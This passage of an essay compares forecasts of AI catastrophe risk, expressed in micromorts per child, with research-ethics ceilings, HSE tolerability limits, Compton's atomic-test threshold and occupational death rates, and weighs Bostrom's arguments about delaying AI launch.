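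Where more children die, a smaller percentage fall in their risk of death would offset the estimated risk from AI. If a child's risk were 5,000 micromorts a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 1 per cent fall would offset the superforecaster's estimate and an 8 per cent fall would offset the AI expert's. Wendler makes a similar point about medical trials, where the same experimental treatment can have a favourable balance of risks and benefits for children with no other treatment and an unfavourable one for children who already have something better.

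The panel expected large gains against diseases of poverty. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The difference of about 1.1 million deaths, spread over today's eight billion people, is about 140 micromorts per person a year. Compared with slow progress, rapid progress adds about 160 micromorts a year of catastrophe risk between 2031 and 2050 if a catastrophe would kill a tenth of people, and about 1,600 if it would kill everyone. The fall in deaths from the three diseases would therefore offset most of the added risk in the first case, but only about a tenth of it in the second.

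A worldwide average doesn't show who benefits. A child in Norway would gain almost nothing from a fall in malaria deaths but would face the same risk of extinction as a child in Nigeria. The forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be the main cause of the fall in the near term, since poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. Some thought AI might help by reducing poverty.

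The timing of benefits also matters, because a benefit in 2050 comes too late for a child who dies in 2030. Bostrom expects AI to take a long time to lower death rates much, since new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most people. He thinks that if death rates change dramatically around the time very powerful AI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall.

### Why a child can afford to wait

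The panel's figures compare slow with rapid progress, but any risk that a better alternative would avoid still counts as net risk. For AI, the obvious alternative is to wait until it is safer.

Bostrom's main models are about how long to delay launch. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. He finds that launching immediately is usually best when the initial risk is low, and that otherwise the best delay is typically a few years. He favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, because researchers learn fastest when they can test the system itself. These results are for the world's population as a whole, and he acknowledges that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young.

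The difference between ages can be very large. At 550 micromorts a year, a ten-year-old has about a 0.55 per cent chance of dying during a ten-year delay. An 80-year-old whose risk is 5 per cent a year, again an assumed figure, has about a 40 per cent chance. Suppose that launching today carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that both would live for centuries if the launch went well. The ten-year-old gains from the delay if it lowers the risk to just under 9.5 per cent, while the 80-year-old loses even if it lowers the risk to zero.

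The child can also expect more from ordinary medical progress. Bostrom notes that a child will very probably reach forty and then benefit from four more decades of advances than someone who is forty today. An old person would need a sudden breakthrough to benefit as much.

If a ten-year delay would halve a 10 per cent risk, launching today would add about 4.5 percentage points to the ten-year-old's risk of death, or 45,000 micromorts. The people who would gain from an earlier launch are mostly older or sicker. A parent who accepted it for their sake would be exposing the child to risk for other people's benefit, which is what the ceiling is meant to limit. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the young care about their parents as the old care about their grandchildren. That may be right for a population, but a guardian cannot use the child's affection for a grandparent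 to justify exposing the child to thousands of times the risk that research rules allow.

Wendler also wants review boards to assess groups separately when a study's balance of risk and benefit differs between them. He wants boards to consider excluding a group that faces much higher risks, but nobody can exclude children from the risks of a worldwide AI launch.

All of this assumes that a safer delay is available. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Development might move to less careful countries or into the military, or restart suddenly after years of progress in hardware. If every realistic delay were as risky as going ahead, the net risk to the child from going ahead could be small or even zero. The claim that AI imposes a net risk on children therefore depends more on whether slowing down works than on any forecast of AI's benefits.

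In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's argument for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though Haggstrom is 58 and should have less to lose from haste than a child. Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, and in the version he posted to an online forum, he says that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. He also appears to have commented, in a discussion of the paper, that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. This limitation matters less here, since a guardian's duty is to one existing child.

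### Limits for risks that people have not agreed to

Researchers must get a parent's permission before putting a child at risk, but most other people who put children at risk need no such permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that driving a car, smoking a cigarette and flushing waste down the drain all expose others to harm. Ordinary life would stop if every such risk needed a guardian's permission. Even in research, the Secretary of HHS can approve studies above the ceiling. The research ceiling therefore probably does not apply directly to a risk that companies and governments create for everyone.

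Regulators have separate limits for risks that people have not agreed to. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which divides risks into three regions.

- **Unacceptable.** HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. When members of the public bear a risk for the general good, this region starts at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, or 100 micromorts. For workers it starts at 1 in 1,000.
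- **Tolerable.** People put up with the risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, on condition that the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable.** Below about one in a million a year, HSE does not usually ask for more.

The public limit of 100 micromorts a year equals a young child's risk from four or five average car trips a day. That is about twice what a limit based on two trips a day would allow. Over eighteen years it adds up to 1,800 micromorts, far more than any research ceiling allows. The table compares the limit with the AI forecasts, spreading each forecast's risk evenly over the years it covers.

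| Forecast | Micromorts a year | Region under the public limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 5th percentile, extinction by 2100 | 0.01 | Broadly acceptable |
| Tournament, median superforecaster, extinction by 2100 | 49 | Tolerable |
| Panel, slow progress, to 2030 | 18 to 180 | Tolerable if at most 56% of people die |
| Panel, slow progress, to 2100 | 27 to 270 | Tolerable if at most 37% die |
| Panel, rapid progress, to 2100 | 140 to 1,400 | Unacceptable |
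| Panel, rapid progress, to 2030 | 220 to 2,200 | Unacceptable |
| Tournament, median AI expert, extinction by 2100 | 390 | Unacceptable |
| Hubinger, extinction within ten years | Over 10,500 | Unacceptable, even for workers |

Replacing the research ceiling with a looser public limit changes the verdict on the median superforecaster's estimate, but not on the median AI expert's or the panel's rapid scenario. It also weakens the reply that benefits justify a higher risk, because HSE's upper limit does not normally rise when an activity becomes more useful. HSE calls these figures guidelines to be applied with common sense, and says that what people tolerate can differ between peace and war.

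Even a tolerable risk must be reduced where reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, says an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guide uses a 2008 value of about £1.65 million for preventing one death, and mentions a suggestion that operators near the upper limit of tolerable risk should spend up to ten times the benefit. Inspectors may ask for more where many children live nearby.

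The superforecaster's estimate of 49 micromorts a year would mean about 3,400 expected deaths a year among the roughly 69 million people in the UK. Halving the risk would therefore be worth about £2.8 billion a year, even without the extra factor. On this approach, AI developers would have to spend a lot on safety even if the estimate of the risk were low.

### Many deaths at once

A per-child ceiling does not account for whether children would die separately or together. Suppose the world has two billion children and each faces a 10-micromort risk every year. That risk could come from scattered accidents that kill about 20,000 children a year, or from a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an event that kills all of them. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases.

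The ceiling does not account for some differences between the two cases. After the first few accidents, people can find the cause and fix it, just as a board can stop a study when a child is harmed. An event that kills everyone would leave nobody to learn from it and no later generations. HSE accepts that some people would give extra weight to the death of a child or to irreversible harm to future generations, but says there are no generally agreed figures for doing so.

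HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people. It treats a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62 per cent by the end of 2050. That is about 4 per cent a year, or 200 times HSE's limit. But the panel's question also counts disasters that cause $100 billion in damage and kill nobody, and it covers all AI in the world, whereas HSE's limit covers one site.

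The withdrawn inspectors' guide extends the limit to larger accidents by lowering the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 500 people may happen a tenth as often as one that kills 50. Extended to 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity, this rule would allow one such event in 80 billion years. The panel's slow forecast to 2030 comes to about one in 5,600 years, 14 million times as often as the rule would allow.

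That ratio is too extreme to use as a verdict. HSE based its limit on a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. It warned that the limit might not suit even a dam failure. No evidence could show that a new technology would cause a catastrophe no more than once in 80 billion years.

The gap arises because HSE's limit for each person does not depend on how many people are exposed, while the limit for large accidents caps total deaths. Under the limit for each person, an activity that exposed all eight billion people could cause 800,000 deaths a year. The rule for extending the large-accident limit gives no extra weight to large accidents beyond the number of deaths, and according to the guide, recent research has questioned such weighting. So someone can think a shared danger needs a stricter limit than a per-child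 ceiling because it reaches so many children, without believing that deaths are worse when they happen together.

### The limit before the first atomic test

Scientists have reportedly set a limit on a risk to everyone at least once. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and the oceans. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided the test should go ahead only if calculations put the chance below three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports instead that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds as slightly less than one in three million.

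The figures differ by a factor of nine, and only the first is clearly a limit. Both accounts rely on an article the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 after interviewing Compton, so neither is a record from the time. She also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The physicist Hans Bethe told Horgan that it had never occurred to him that the test would ignite the atmosphere.

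A risk of three in a million is 3 micromorts for each person alive, and a risk of one in three million is about 0.33. Both fall within the range of the research ceilings, which run from 0.06 to 10 micromorts. For a young child, the larger risk equals that of about 50 average car trips and the smaller that of about six. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, even the smaller risk comes to nearly 800 expected deaths.

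The median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 3,800 micromorts, more than 1,200 times the looser figure of three in a million. The tournament's 5th percentile, 0.9 micromorts, is below that figure but above the stricter one of one in three million. Compton's figure is hard to apply to AI, though, because it was for a single test and physicists could calculate whether the reaction would spread. No comparable calculation exists for AI, so a developer who accepted his limit could not show that an advanced system met it.

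### Firefighters and paramedics

In *Two Dogmas of Research Ethics*, the philosopher Alex John London proposes a limit between research rules and public safety. He argues that research risks not offset by benefits to the participant should be no greater than those society permits in similar activities. He counts these risks cumulatively, so many small ones could together exceed the limit. London (2022), in *For the Common Good*, calls this requirement "social consistency".

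Four features make an activity similar to research.

1. The risk adds nothing to its value. Rock climbing fails this test, because danger is part of the appeal.
2. Public bodies actively supervise it, so the level of risk reflects some deliberate judgement.
3. The people at risk bear it mainly for others' benefit.
4. They put their safety in the hands of identifiable experts, who then have a duty to protect them.

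London suggests volunteer firefighters and paramedics as the most promising comparison. But they control much of their own risk, so he doubts that research should be as dangerous as the worst parts of their work.

AI development has the first and last of these features, because the chance of catastrophe adds nothing to AI's usefulness and the public depends on a few identifiable companies to prevent it. The benefits are more mixed, since children might share in them and the companies certainly would.

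London also denies that enough benefit to society can justify a greater risk to an individual. He requires any risk to be no greater than necessary for sound research, so under his approach Bostrom's average gain for the whole population would not by itself justify the risk to a child.

London gives no death rates for firefighters. According to HSE's figures for 1999/2000, the risk of death from supervised work in Britain was about 77 micromorts a year in farming, forestry and fishing on land, 47 in construction and fewer than 3 in services. The median superforecaster's estimate of 49 a year is close to the risk in construction at the time, and the median AI expert's estimate of 390 is about five times the risk in farming, forestry and fishing.

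Those workers were paid adults who had chosen their jobs, and London's volunteers also choose to take part. A four-year-old cannot volunteer, and Habitat for Humanity bars even willing fifteen-year-olds from its building sites. If we base the limit for children on how society treats young volunteers, the limit is well below the risk of construction work.
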